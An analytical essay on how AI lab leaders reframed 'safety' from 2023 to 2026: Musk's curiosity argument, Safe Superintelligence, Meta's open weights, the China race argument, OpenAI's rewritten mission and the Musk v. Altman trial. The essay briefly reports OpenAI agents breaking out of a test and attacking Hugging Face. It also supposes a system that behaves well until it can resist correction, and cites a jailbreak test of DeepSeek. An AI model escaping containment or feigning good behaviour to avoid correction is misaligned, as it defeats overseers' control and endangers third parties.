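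Musk also considered too few alternatives. He said humanity was "just much more interesting than not-humanity", but a superintelligence could use the same land and energy to build an enormous telescope or simulate a million societies stranger than ours. People would be safe only if they were more interesting than every alternative, and remained so after the superintelligence had finished studying them.

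The first step assumes that a lab can choose what a superhuman AI will care about. OpenAI's Superalignment team began working on that problem in the same month, and OpenAI admitted that it had no solution. A lab that knew how to make a machine maximally curious could presumably make it care about people directly.

Tesmanian reported that Musk told his audience he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so xAI would try to "grow an AI in a good way". Altman had reasoned similarly in 2015, when he proposed a lab to compete with Google because he thought nobody could stop AI. Musk also called xAI "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, McBride and Metz (2023) reported in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*.

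Two years later Musk said that even if AI proved bad for humanity, he would still want to be there to see it, as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*. His remark is a counterexample to his own argument, because it suggests that someone can find humanity's ruin interesting enough to watch.

### "Join the club"

In July 2026 Musk conceded that creating OpenAI had helped accelerate AI, as its critics had argued since its first years. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview with the editor of The Economist, he said that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that Anthropic, which came out of OpenAI, now led the field. He said his actions had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". Everything seemed to lead to acceleration, he said, so a person could be sad about it "or join the club".

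The admission is striking because Musk called a colleague a jackass in 2018 for warning him about starting a race. It is also convenient, because if every choice leads to acceleration, nobody is much to blame for making one. Musk did not list xAI among the causes, but he agreed when the interviewer remarked that he had certainly joined the club.

He had also changed his mind about stopping AI. In 2023 he would have paused it if he could. Now he thought that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely result of AI was abundance for everyone. When the interviewer reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, he said the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to look on the bright side.

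In 2023 he had used chimpanzees to show that a cleverer species can let another live. In 2026 he used them again to argue that humans would probably not be in control within ten years, since nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge of people. Taken together, the two comparisons describe a world in which people survive for as long as the machines choose to leave them alone, which most researchers who worry about misalignment would count as a failure.

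As a safeguard, Musk proposed that leading labs have a week or two to examine one another's models before release. According to Fortune, he wanted the government to step in only if a company ignored a problem that a rival had found. Competitors have the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to report them, but they also have a reason to exaggerate. They would also benefit commercially from an early look at a rival's best model. Like the rule Altman proposed for OpenAI's board in 2015, the plan would cover only what a lab releases.

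### Safe like a nuclear reactor

Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" on its website, as quoted in Fortune (2025). It said it would "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

Sutskever told Bloomberg that month that the "safe" in the company's name meant "safe like nuclear safety" rather than "trust and safety". GZERO Media, which quoted the interview, explained that internet companies usually call their content moderation teams "trust and safety". No other founder had rejected the release sense of "safety" so explicitly. Sutskever wanted to prevent the equivalent of a meltdown, rather than stop a chatbot from insulting people. He had already used that analogy at OpenAI in July 2023, according to *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts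 on AI safety (July 2023)*.

He also told Bloomberg that the company would be insulated from outside pressure because it would "not do anything else" before superintelligence. He was evidently thinking of his Superalignment team, which had struggled for computing power at a company with a hugely popular product. A lab without products would have no launches competing with its research.

The nuclear analogy doesn't support Safe Superintelligence's plan very well. Engineers learned to make reactors safe by building small experimental ones, running them for years and studying what went wrong, not by holding off until they could build the largest one imaginable. Customers are also only one source of pressure. The company has raised about $3 billion from investors, who will eventually want a return, and a lab that advances "as fast as possible" is in a race even if it sells nothing.

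Sutskever did not say how he would measure whether safety was ahead. In September 2024 he told Reuters that he had identified a new "mountain" to climb, and that once the company reached the top, everything people knew about AI would change again. "At that point, the most important superintelligence safety work will take place," he said in the interview, which The Star reprinted as *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024). This resembles Legg's old argument that nobody can make AGI safe before understanding it. The position is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise that safety will always be ahead, because the most important safety work would come after the company reached the top.

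In the same interview, Reuters asked whether he would release an AI as smart as a human before superintelligence. Three months earlier he would have said no, but now he replied that the question was whether such an AI was safe and a force for good in the world.

Sutskever went further in November 2025, in a conversation with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He still saw merit in going straight to superintelligence, because it kept a lab out of day-to-day market competition. But he said the plan might change, because superintelligence might take longer than expected and because it would be valuable for people to see the most powerful AI in use. He now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, and said that even a lab that went straight to superintelligence would have to release it in stages.

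Sutskever's reason was that people find it very hard to imagine AI much stronger than what they have used, so they don't prepare for it. Patel added that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system had become reliable largely because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. OpenAI had made both points in favour of iterative deployment. Sutskever now accepted much of his former company's theory, although he had co-led its team on controlling superintelligent AI, for which that theory was least likely to work.

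Sutskever wanted people to see powerful AI so that governments and rival labs would take the danger seriously, which was still a different aim from "trust and safety". He expected companies to become much more cautious once they could feel how powerful their systems were, and there is some evidence for that. In July 2026 more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools for a verifiable slowdown. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* lists Sutskever among the signatories, along with Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. However, releasing a model gives useful warning only of dangers that appear gradually. If a system behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction, releasing it early would falsely reassure people.

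### Zuckerberg and the superintelligent lawyer

Meta, whose leaders had not signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, published the weights of its Llama models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended this as the safer course. In an essay quoted by TIME, he wrote that openness would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" and would make the world "more prosperous and safer".

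This was close to Altman's answer to Steven Levy in 2015, but Zuckerberg improved on it by treating accidental and deliberate harm separately. He argued that outsiders could inspect an open model and find its faults, which would help with accidents. Against deliberate harm, governments and large companies could run the same models on far more computers than a criminal could, so he expected defenders to stay stronger. Altman's version had relied on everyone having AI of roughly equal strength.

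If safety depends on large institutions having more computing power than everyone else, then publishing model weights does less to spread power than Zuckerberg suggested. Critics said in TIME that open models had already led to harms such as deepfakes and might lead to much worse. Unlike OpenAI, Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so it gave up relatively little by publishing them, and its strategy put financial pressure on competitors that sold access.

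A year later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025), Zuckerberg wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared "as broadly as possible", but that it would "raise novel safety concerns". Meta would therefore have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not say what the new concerns were. In 2024 he had presented openness as a way to achieve safety, but he now gave safety as a reason to limit openness, much as OpenAI's launch post had used "safely" to limit distribution. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, thought Meta might be preparing to publish less.

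In August 2026 he returned to the subject at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, where he called the balance of power "the foundation of safety". For example, he argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He also wrote that Meta would soon "resume releasing some open source models", which implies that it had stopped.

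The example works because a court has a judge and gives both sides a turn to speak. Zuckerberg thought the same reasoning applied to hacking, where software companies could use AI to repair their systems. That may well be right in the long run, though an attacker needs only one unrepaired system. He was less sure about biological weapons. He proposed tighter control of dangerous materials and wrote that Meta should adjust its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", but the first example of an engineered disease could itself be a catastrophe.

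Zuckerberg also tried to recast misalignment as a problem about power. He argued that because people disagree about what is good, a single superintelligence would have to favour some values over others and could not be benevolent to everyone. No machine can satisfy everybody, but people who fear misalignment mostly worry about outcomes that nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as death.

He wanted billions of personal agents, each serving its user's interests rather than Meta's, instead of one superintelligence. He wrote that if billions of people were using and scrutinising such agents, "then we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This relies heavily on users' judgment. Billions of people use products they wish they used less, and a user can't easily tell whether advice from an agent much cleverer than they are is good or just pleasing.

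Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is the hardest case for Zuckerberg's theory. He wrote that a self-improving system might get a hundred times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. At that ratio, a system running on 1% of the world's computers would slightly outweigh the other 99%. He proposed that labs devote the "significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals. But if 80% went to people and 20% to a system a hundred times as efficient, the system would still be 25 times as strong. The balance would hold only if the improvements reached everyone's agents almost at once. That might happen, because the same companies would run both, but they would have to share their most valuable asset quickly.

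Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, called Meta's path "one of human replacement and disempowerment" and wanted governments to arrange a pause (Fortune, 2026). Zuckerberg, by contrast, thought the most dangerous course was for labs to train powerful models and keep them to themselves. By that standard, Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 was dangerous, and so was Safe Superintelligence's founding plan.

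### How the careless rival became China

Musk had privately warned OpenAI's founders about China in 2017, but in public the labs had mostly described the dangerous rival as one that would be careless or cut corners. From 2024, they increasingly described it by its government.

On 25 July 2024, two days after Zuckerberg's defence of open weights, Altman asked in The Washington Post whether the United States and its allies would lead in AI and spread its benefits, or whether authoritarian states and movements would use it "to cement and expand their power" (reproduced in Losey, 2024, *The Future of AI*). Altman, who nine years earlier had wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, now wanted to prevent a dictatorship from doing so.

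This changed why a rival's winning the race would be dangerous. A careless developer's AI may malfunction, while an authoritarian government may do harm with AI that works as intended. A repressive country can be very careful about engineering, and a lab in a democracy can be reckless. Treating "careless" and "authoritarian" as the same thing lets people use evidence of one as proof of the other.

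Altman's first proposal in *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one* was for American companies to secure their systems "to ensure that our coalition maintains the lead". Security in this sense mainly prevents theft by a rival. Zuckerberg, by contrast, had argued that China would probably steal closed models anyway, since their weights can fit on a thumb drive. The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for safety laws, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), but thought his proposals did not deal with the whole problem.

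Amodei set out a fuller strategy that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear, even if temporary, advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply of chips, building quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then use its strength to deter those adversaries and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that joined. His company's *Core views* had warned about any lab or country racing, but he now wanted one group of countries to win.

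In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that came close to the best American ones and published its weights. Some people concluded that American limits on selling advanced chips to China had failed, but Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's releases made the limits "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", as ChinaTalk quoted him. He told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies had been able to build models at or near the frontier and that a Chinese company had now joined them, which made chips more important if talent was no longer the obstacle.

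OpenAI was blunter in March 2025, when it sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. It began by quoting an order by President Trump that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance", and said it hoped that "American-led AI built on democratic principles" would prevail over the AI of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI was now asking the world's most powerful government to stay ahead, although Musk's 2015 draft of the company's launch post had warned against concentrating the power of digital intelligence too much.

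OpenAI could reply that a world led by democracies would spread power more widely than one led by a dictatorship, and that it wanted people everywhere to have access to AI, which OpenAI (2025) called "freedom of intelligence". But the submission also served the company's own interests. In it, OpenAI asked for permission to train on copyrighted works, warning that otherwise "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek became well known.

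### The argument that democracies must lead

Anthropic has made the most careful version of this case, in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, and in Amodei's essays of that summer. It runs roughly like this:

1. Powerful AI will give its owner an enormous military advantage. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.
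2. AI will also make dictatorship more durable. Tyrants have always needed soldiers and policemen, who can refuse an order, and machines might do that work instead.
3. China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded labs close to the frontier, and its government already uses AI for censorship and surveillance.
4. If democracies stop, China will carry on.
5. Democracies should therefore keep a lead, chiefly by denying China advanced chips.

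The second step is the most persuasive. It concerns safety in the power sense, but it applies to any government, including an American one. Amodei accepted this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that AI might soon be too powerful to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he wanted the United States to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons at home and stop its agencies from buying personal data in bulk. OpenAI's appeal to "global dominance" contained no such limits on the leading power, but Amodei's limits are only proposals, while the United States already has the lead.

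Anthropic argued that Chinese labs were careless too, reporting that only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. When an American government institute tested models using a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that DeepSeek did little to prevent misuse, but it doesn't show that Chinese labs are more likely to lose control of an AI. The incident that most alarmed the industry in 2026 happened at OpenAI, whose agents broke out of a test that July and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

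The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation in Japan, argued that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, then governing AI "cannot stop at the boundary of a single democratic coalition". A misaligned system built in Beijing would be just as dangerous to people in California. A lead reduces that danger only if the leader can use it to influence what the others build.

### Does it license any speed?

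Critics mainly object that the argument sets no limit on racing. If a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe, and China is only months behind, then each month an American lab spends on testing brings that catastrophe closer. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about export controls but thought Amodei's January 2026 essay essentially affirmed a commitment to racing, on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

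Zuckerberg has come closest to proving the critics right. In his August 2026 essay he wrote that delaying releases "by even a month may cede America's lead", and that falling behind would almost certainly threaten national security more than any particular problem AI caused. He allowed that labs with a lead of more than a few months might take longer over new risks. But he thought AI was probably the most competitive industry in history and that rivals copied innovations within months, so labs would rarely have such a lead.

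Anthropic replies that a lead makes caution possible. In *2028* it argued that a close race would push companies to release models without proper tests and make governments reluctant to regulate. It wanted to widen the gap by slowing China down with tighter chip controls rather than by speeding up American labs. This applies Bostrom's earlier point about a comfortable lead to countries. It is a fair answer to the charge that racing must mean recklessness, but it has the same weakness as Bostrom's point, since a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to take more care.

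In September 2026 Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed slowing AI progress. He wrote that giving up AI would leave it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". He wanted to put outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, then to set common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, then to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought this could allow the extra year or two he wanted for alignment research while the United States kept its lead.

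If Chinese labs keep up their pace whatever the Americans do, a twelve-month lead gives American labs only twelve extra months for safety work. They could stop for one year or work at half speed for two, and either way the lead would be gone at the end. In May Anthropic thought that tighter controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is about the extra time Amodei wanted, so the lead could cover the whole slowdown, but only if the United States used up all of it. At the time Anthropic estimated that the actual lead was "at least several months", which would allow a much shorter slowdown.

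Amodei can therefore gain the time and keep the lead only if China slows down too, either because it lacks chips or because it agrees to. Anthropic cited an estimate that China's Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American chipmaker Nvidia. Yet Chinese labs were still just months behind, which Anthropic blamed on smuggling, other loopholes and distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers of a better one. Zuckerberg supported the chip controls but defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

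The other American labs now say they want to slow down as well. Altman, who in 2024 had complained that Washington was not treating AI with enough urgency, wrote in September 2026, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Ingham, 2026, *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*). A few days earlier, Pachocki had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). His statement is the clearest answer any of them has given to the charge that labs use fear of China to excuse any speed. But none of the three offered to slow down alone for long. The usual reason, Fortune (2026) reported, is that a company that did so would lose ground to "less cautious rivals".

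In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, summarised the response of three Chinese researchers, who thought Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at the same time. One of them, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Amodei told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, found this remark alarming from someone who wanted to avoid a cold war.

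Countries have often negotiated from strength, so wanting both cooperation and containment isn't necessarily a contradiction. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that China would never accept an agreement that kept it permanently in second place, but that the United States could use the threat of trade restrictions to get a mutual one. On that view, the United States can bargain with chip controls, but it must be willing to give up part of its lead in exchange for a slowdown that both sides can verify. So far, Amodei has asked for the slowdown and also for the United States to keep its lead.

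## 2025 and 2026: Missions rewritten and founding words in court

While the labs were starting to describe China as the careless rival, OpenAI was rewriting its official mission. American nonprofits must state their mission on Form 990, a public annual tax return. Willison (2026) explained in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that this statement has some legal weight, because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. OpenAI's forms for 2016 to 2024 contain six versions of its mission.

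| Tax year | What OpenAI is for | "Open" | "Safe" or "safely" | Financial return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | To "advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit "humanity as a whole" | "openly share our plans and capabilities" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2018, 2019 | Same | Absent | Same | Same |
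| 2020 | Same, without "as a whole" | Absent | Same | Same |
| 2021 | To "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity" | Absent | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Same |
| 2022, 2023 | To build AI "that safely benefits humanity" | Absent | "Safely" added, the rest as in 2021 | Same |
| 2024 | To "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Absent | Absent | Absent |

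"Openly" was the first of these words that OpenAI removed. In its return for 2016, which the website Siviq reproduces, OpenAI wrote that it was building AI as part of a larger community and wanted to openly share its plans and capabilities. The return for 2018 omits that sentence. According to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, an officer signed the 2018 return on 15 November 2019, the same month OpenAI published the full GPT-2.

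The removed sentence was about openness on plans and capabilities, not research papers or model weights. Bostrom had favoured that kind of openness. The Charter had given OpenAI a reason to publish less research, but that reason doesn't justify keeping its plans private.

When OpenAI applied for tax exemption in 2016, it wrote that it did not plan to play "any role in developing commercial products or equipment" and intended to make its research "freely available to the public", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The stated intention to share research went further than the launch post, which only encouraged researchers to publish. It was also hard to reconcile with Sutskever's statement to the other founders that January that OpenAI need not share the science. A spokesperson later said that OpenAI could best accomplish its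 mission by developing products, many of them free, that help people solve problems.

### When "safely" came in

Until 2021 OpenAI's stated aim was to help others build safe AI. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 still has the phrase "help the world build safe AI technology". In the return for 2021, which Intellispect reproduces, OpenAI proposed to build the technology itself and "responsibly deploy" it for the world's benefit. The word "deploy" also added the sense of safety that concerns how AI is released, about a year and a half after OpenAI had begun selling access to GPT-3.

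"Safely" first appears in OpenAI's mission for 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT. The AI would "safely" benefit humanity, a phrase vague enough to cover both a chatbot's medical advice and a superintelligence. In the 2015 launch post, the same word had limited how widely OpenAI would distribute AI.

OpenAI made a stronger commitment further down the same return, writing that its related companies were legally bound to pursue the mission, "such as following uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", and to do so "unencumbered by profit incentives". The next year's return kept the legal duty but left out both phrases. Altman signed it in November 2024, a year before the version that made the news.

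He signed the return for 2024 on 17 November 2025. Its mission statement is a single sentence that omits "safe", "safely" and the clause about financial return. All eight earlier statements included "safe", but only those for 2022 and 2023 included "safely". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported in Fortune that OpenAI had removed "safely", a word "found in every IRS filing previously". This is wrong about the mission statements, as Gioino's own list of them shows, and may come from confusing "safely" with "safe". The headline's count is also wrong, because six versions make five changes.

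OpenAI removed references to safety only from the mission, although Gioino also wrote that it had removed them from the whole form. In the section on its achievements, a passage on the Safety and Security Committee it formed in May 2024 still mentioned building AI that "safely benefits humanity". OpenAI also reported giving $7.6 million in grants, nearly three times as much as the year before, including some for research on alignment and safety. It didn't mention that it had dissolved the Superalignment team in the same month it formed the committee.

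### A retreat, or an older sentence

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, drew attention to the missing word. In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, he argued that by rewriting its mission OpenAI was openly ranking profit above product safety. He linked the change to OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to become a more conventional business. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares. Altman signed the shortened mission a few weeks later.

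OpenAI's explanation is that it changed the wording of its mission but not the goal. In a statement that Gioino quoted, the company wrote that it would pursue the mission mainly by trying to build "safe AGI" and letting the world share in the gains. On this account, safety had moved from the description of the goal to that of the means.

The new mission is nearly word for word the opening of OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI wrote that sentence before it withheld GPT-2, when it was more cautious about releases than it has been since, so it's hard to treat the wording as a sign of retreat. But OpenAI reused only that sentence and left out the next one, in which it promised to attempt to "directly build safe and beneficial AGI". The form had room for both, since the previous mission was more than three times as long as the new one.

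Ebrahim's inference has another weakness. The same edit deleted OpenAI's promise to make AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", yet five months later Altman put broad distribution first among the company's principles. If that deletion didn't show that OpenAI had lost interest in distribution, deleting "safely" is poor evidence that it had lost interest in safety. Leike's account of a safety team struggling for computing power is much better evidence.

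Ebrahim's argument is stronger about money. "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" has a plain meaning, and OpenAI deleted it just as it adopted a structure meant to attract investors. But the phrase had been awkward since 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary. Ebrahim notes that Microsoft could earn up to 100 times its initial investment. Deleting the phrase made OpenAI's tax return more accurate about a change that had mostly happened already.

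The wording may still matter because of a condition in the 2025 agreement. Ebrahim explains that when the directors of the business decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not the company's finances. Suppose testers find that a new model would be useful to a billion people but would also help criminals defraud a hundred thousand. A director could once have objected that the mission required AI to benefit humanity "safely", but would now have to argue that the victims are part of "all of humanity" too. The missing word makes no difference if the danger is extinction, because an AGI that killed everyone would fail the mission under either wording.

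Deleting "safely" therefore weakened the release sense more than the misalignment sense. Ebrahim had the release sense in mind, since he cited lawsuits over OpenAI's products that alleged psychological manipulation and wrongful death.

He also listed real safeguards. The foundation's safety committee may be able to halt a release, and the foundation appoints every director of the business, so it has much more control than its quarter of the shares would suggest. But all but one of the directors sit on both boards, so they are mostly overseeing themselves.

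### Power comes first again

Altman published *Our principles* on 26 April 2026, two days before Musk arrived at a courthouse in Oakland for the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. Its five principles are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include safety, which had its own heading in the Charter.

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
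|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | Avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power" | First principle: "resist the potential of this technology to consolidate power" |
| Remedy | Use OpenAI's influence over AGI for the benefit of all | Give everyone access, and make key decisions democratically |
| Misalignment | Research to make AGI safe, under "Long-term safety" | "Technical alignment", under "Resilience" |
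| A careful rival close to AGI | Stop competing and help it | No such promise |
| Publishing research | Most of it for now, less later | Not mentioned |
| Leading in capabilities | Necessary for influence | Not mentioned |

With the first principle, OpenAI returned to the power sense of safety and to language close to its founders'. In 2015 Musk and Altman had each drafted a sentence about spreading AI technology "as broadly as possible". Altman now wanted to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". But in 2015 he had told Levy that what OpenAI built would be open source. In 2026 he wrote that OpenAI had to "build products" through which people could use AI, and did not offer to publish the research or the weights.

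This protects people from being denied access, but does less to protect them from the company that provides it. A user who depends on OpenAI's computers has only as much power as OpenAI allows. The omission of competing providers, which The Decoder had noticed, matters because users who can switch to another company have some power over the one they use now.

Altman wrote that decisions about AI should follow democratic processes and "not just" be made by the labs. This is better than his 2015 proposal that five prominent men decide what was good for the world. But he named no parliament, regulator or procedure, and "not just" implies that the labs would still be among those deciding. The Decoder asked how democratic processes would work while AI companies were putting millions of dollars into political campaigns.

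Altman named only one threat from concentrated power, a "small handful of companies" that control superintelligence. He didn't mention governments, though OpenAI had signed a deal with the Department of War on February 28. Anthropic had refused that month to give the American military unrestricted use of its models. The Decoder thought *Our principles* was probably in part a reply to criticism of OpenAI's deal. In June, Altman and Pachocki listed governments and individuals as well as companies among the possible holders of too much power.

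Earlier in April, Altman had explained his fear of concentrated power more vividly in a blog post written after an alleged arson attack on his home. He compared the struggle over AGI to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts whoever wants to rule with it. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quoted his explanation that the ring was "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself. Musk had accused Hassabis of much the same philosophy in 2016, and a year later Sutskever and Brockman had worried that Musk held it.

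According to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026), his solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. In the novel, the heroes destroy the ring, which is closer to what people who want to stop AI development are asking for. Sharing access makes sense if the danger is that one person will rule everyone else, but it does nothing about an AI that no owner can control.

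### What Altman put under "resilience"

OpenAI uses "resilience" to mean society's ability to withstand and recover from disruption. Altman's first example was a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. Defending against such a pathogen would take medical countermeasures that work regardless of which pathogen it is, and one lab can't supply those alone. His other example was hacking, where he wanted to use AI quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure.

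Both examples concern people who misuse AI, so "safety" here mostly has the release sense. But the work has moved from the company to everyone else. In 2020 OpenAI relied on checking its customers and cutting off those who broke the rules. Altman now treated some dangerous capabilities as something society would have to live with. That is realistic, since a lab can't prevent misuse of a rival's model, but it also makes blaming society easier when a release goes badly.

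In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June, OpenAI compared resilience to the seat belts, traffic laws and crash tests that made cars broadly beneficial. People made cars safer by studying crashes. The comparison suits fraud and most hacking, where victims and companies can also learn from each failure. It suits an engineered plague less well and a misaligned superintelligence hardly at all, because these might leave few or no survivors to learn from the failure.

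In *Our principles*, Altman turned to misalignment only after setting out these defences. He wrote that resilience was not OpenAI's "only safety strategy" and that it also had to make safe systems and continue its alignment work. "Safety" here includes social defences, well-made products and alignment. In the next sentence, he expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to solve "serious alignment, safety, or societal problems" before going further, which treats safety as separate from the other two. Under the broad meaning, OpenAI can count almost anything useful as safety work, while the narrow one excludes the danger of losing control, which comes under "alignment".

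Altman also called OpenAI's earlier nervousness about publishing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry", though he credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment. He was right that GPT-2 did little known harm, but that doesn't show the caution was misplaced. In 2019 OpenAI had said it wasn't sure the model was dangerous, and Jack Clark had defended the delay as practice for handling stronger systems.

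Altman wrote that OpenAI would err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax its limits as evidence came in. He could also imagine periods when it would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which presumably means giving people less access. Like the Charter, *Our principles* has no rule for when one aim should give way to another.

### The promise to step aside

In *Our principles*, Altman left out the Charter's promise that if a careful rival came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Desmarais took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI hasn't said so, and the Charter on its website still included the promise in June, so it is unclear whether the promise still binds the company. Altman promised in the same document to be transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change, but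 he did not explain this omission.

The closest replacement is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" before proceeding. This is broader than the Charter's promise because it could apply when OpenAI is ahead, but it is also much weaker. Altman wrote "we expect" rather than the Charter's "we commit", and he gave no trigger comparable to the Charter's better-than-even chance of AGI within two years.

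OpenAI omitted the promise when it was becoming relevant. Three months later, Musk said that Anthropic led the field, and Anthropic is safety-conscious by most people's standards. If OpenAI had kept the promise, it could still have argued that Anthropic was not "value-aligned" or that AGI was not close enough, but it would have had to make one of those arguments in public.

The trial confirmed that OpenAI met with Anthropic about a possible merger in November 2023, while Altman was out of his job, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. Like the plan promised in the Charter, a merger would have turned two competing labs into one. But the talks took place during a crisis over who should run OpenAI, and Axios did not report that anyone invoked the Charter.

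### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, argued that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and he sought Altman's removal from the board and damages for OpenAI's charitable arm. He told the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity." AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) summarised both sides' arguments.

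Musk argued that the founders' promise to humanity depended on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit, because people who can't take the profits have less reason to keep the technology to themselves. He had complained in 2023 that OpenAI had become closed and served Microsoft. But in 2017 he had wanted to run a for-profit OpenAI himself and own most of its shares, so he was a poor witness for the idea that only a nonprofit could be trusted.

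OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this and sued because he could not control the company. In 2024 it had already published Sutskever's email to argue that "open" had always referred to AI's benefits rather than its science. If that is what the founders meant, a company can still call itself open when it keeps its model closed, sells access to it and gives some access away for free.

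Both sides appealed mainly to the power sense of safety. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of taking for themselves what belonged to the public. Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought nobody should control AGI alone, "no matter how good their intents". Sutskever had made the same argument against Musk in 2017, refusing to rely on Musk's assurance that he didn't want absolute control.

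The principle also applies to Altman. OpenAI's board tried to dismiss him in November 2023, but he returned within days, and two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Both testified about the decision, and Murati's account of his candour gave the jury another reason to ask who could restrain him. Altman could reply that he doesn't own a controlling share and that the directors can still remove him, but the 2023 attempt shows how hard that would be when staff and investors want him to stay.

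Brockman's testimony was relevant to the clause about financial return, because he told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. In the 2017 email "Honest Thoughts", he and Sutskever had admitted that they failed to press Musk about control partly because they were thinking about what their shares would be worth. Brockman's stake gives him a strong financial reason to prefer OpenAI's growth to a long delay, though it doesn't prove that he stopped caring about safety.

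On 18 May, after three weeks of evidence and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims. Because the claims had missed the legal deadline, the court did not have to decide whether the founders had made a binding promise or whether anyone had broken it.

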